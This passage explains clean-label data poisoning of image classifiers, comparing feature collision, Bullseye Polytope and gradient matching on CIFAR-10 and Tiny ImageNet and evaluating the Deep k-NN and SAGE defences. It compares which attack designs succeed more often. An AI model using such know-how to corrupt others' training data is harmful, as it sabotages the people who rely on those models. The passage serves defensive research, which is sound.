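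Training from scratch is even harder to attack, because the victim starts with random features and may never develop the ones the attacker used to create the collision. This can't be the whole explanation, since gradient matching also uses a single fully trained reference model. Gradient matching probably works better because its objective includes every layer.

Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, is an exception. Aghakhani and colleagues cite an independent benchmark in which Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of attempts against networks trained from scratch, 12 points more than gradient matching. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, compared with 26% for gradient matching. The share of the base class that the attacker controls may explain this. When half of the class carries features resembling the target's, retraining can't simply move a few outliers back into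 an otherwise clean class. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) follows that benchmark and uses 250 poisons on Tiny ImageNet, half of the 500 training images in a class, but 500 on CIFAR-10, only a tenth of a class.

### Success rates in 2026

Han and colleagues tested three of these attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 victim, using 20 pairs of base and target images for each result. The columns labelled 8, 16 and 22 give the success rates at those poison budgets, which are measured in colour levels out of 255.

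| Attack | Victim's training | 8 | 16 | 22 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Transfer learning | 15% | 25% | 35% | 94.55–94.60% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer learning | 100% | 100% | 95% | 94.57–94.58% |
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 75% | 95% | 100% | 94.86–94.91% |

In the table, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching face different kinds of victim, so their results don't show which attack is better. Bullseye Polytope is tested in transfer learning, where the victim starts from a pre-trained extractor that the attacker knows. For gradient matching, the attacker knows the architecture and training procedure but not the weights that training will produce. Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope face the same kind of victim, and the large gap between their results suggests that centring the poisons on the target works much better than making each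 one collide with it. With 20 trials, one success or failure changes the success rate by 5 points.

Han and colleagues don't report the accuracy of an unpoisoned network, so the table doesn't show exactly how much each attack lowers accuracy. The drop is probably very small, since the accuracies in the table are about the same as those other groups report for a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10.

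Han and colleagues also tested defences, including Deep k-NN, which removes an image if its label differs from those of its nearest neighbours in feature space. At a budget of 22/255, Deep k-NN found on average 219 of the 500 Bullseye poisons but only 56 of the gradient-matching ones. This fits earlier evidence that gradient-matching poisons stay among images of their own class, although the victims differed here too.

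The success rates after filtering are harder to interpret. At 8/255, Deep k-NN removed only 19 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94.87% to 89.73%, although the defence removed only about 205 of the 50,000 images. Removing so few images can't plausibly explain a five-point drop in accuracy. The networks trained after filtering may have used a different training recipe, which could also have weakened the attack.

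Han and colleagues' defence, SAGE, compares each training image with two known poisons and 20 known clean images in the feature space of a separate network trained on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisons for each of the three attacks, including gradient matching. It removed fewer than 1,000 images in total, so it did not simply discard the whole base class of 5,000. Gradient-matching poisons may therefore look normal in the victim's feature space and still resemble one another in another network's.
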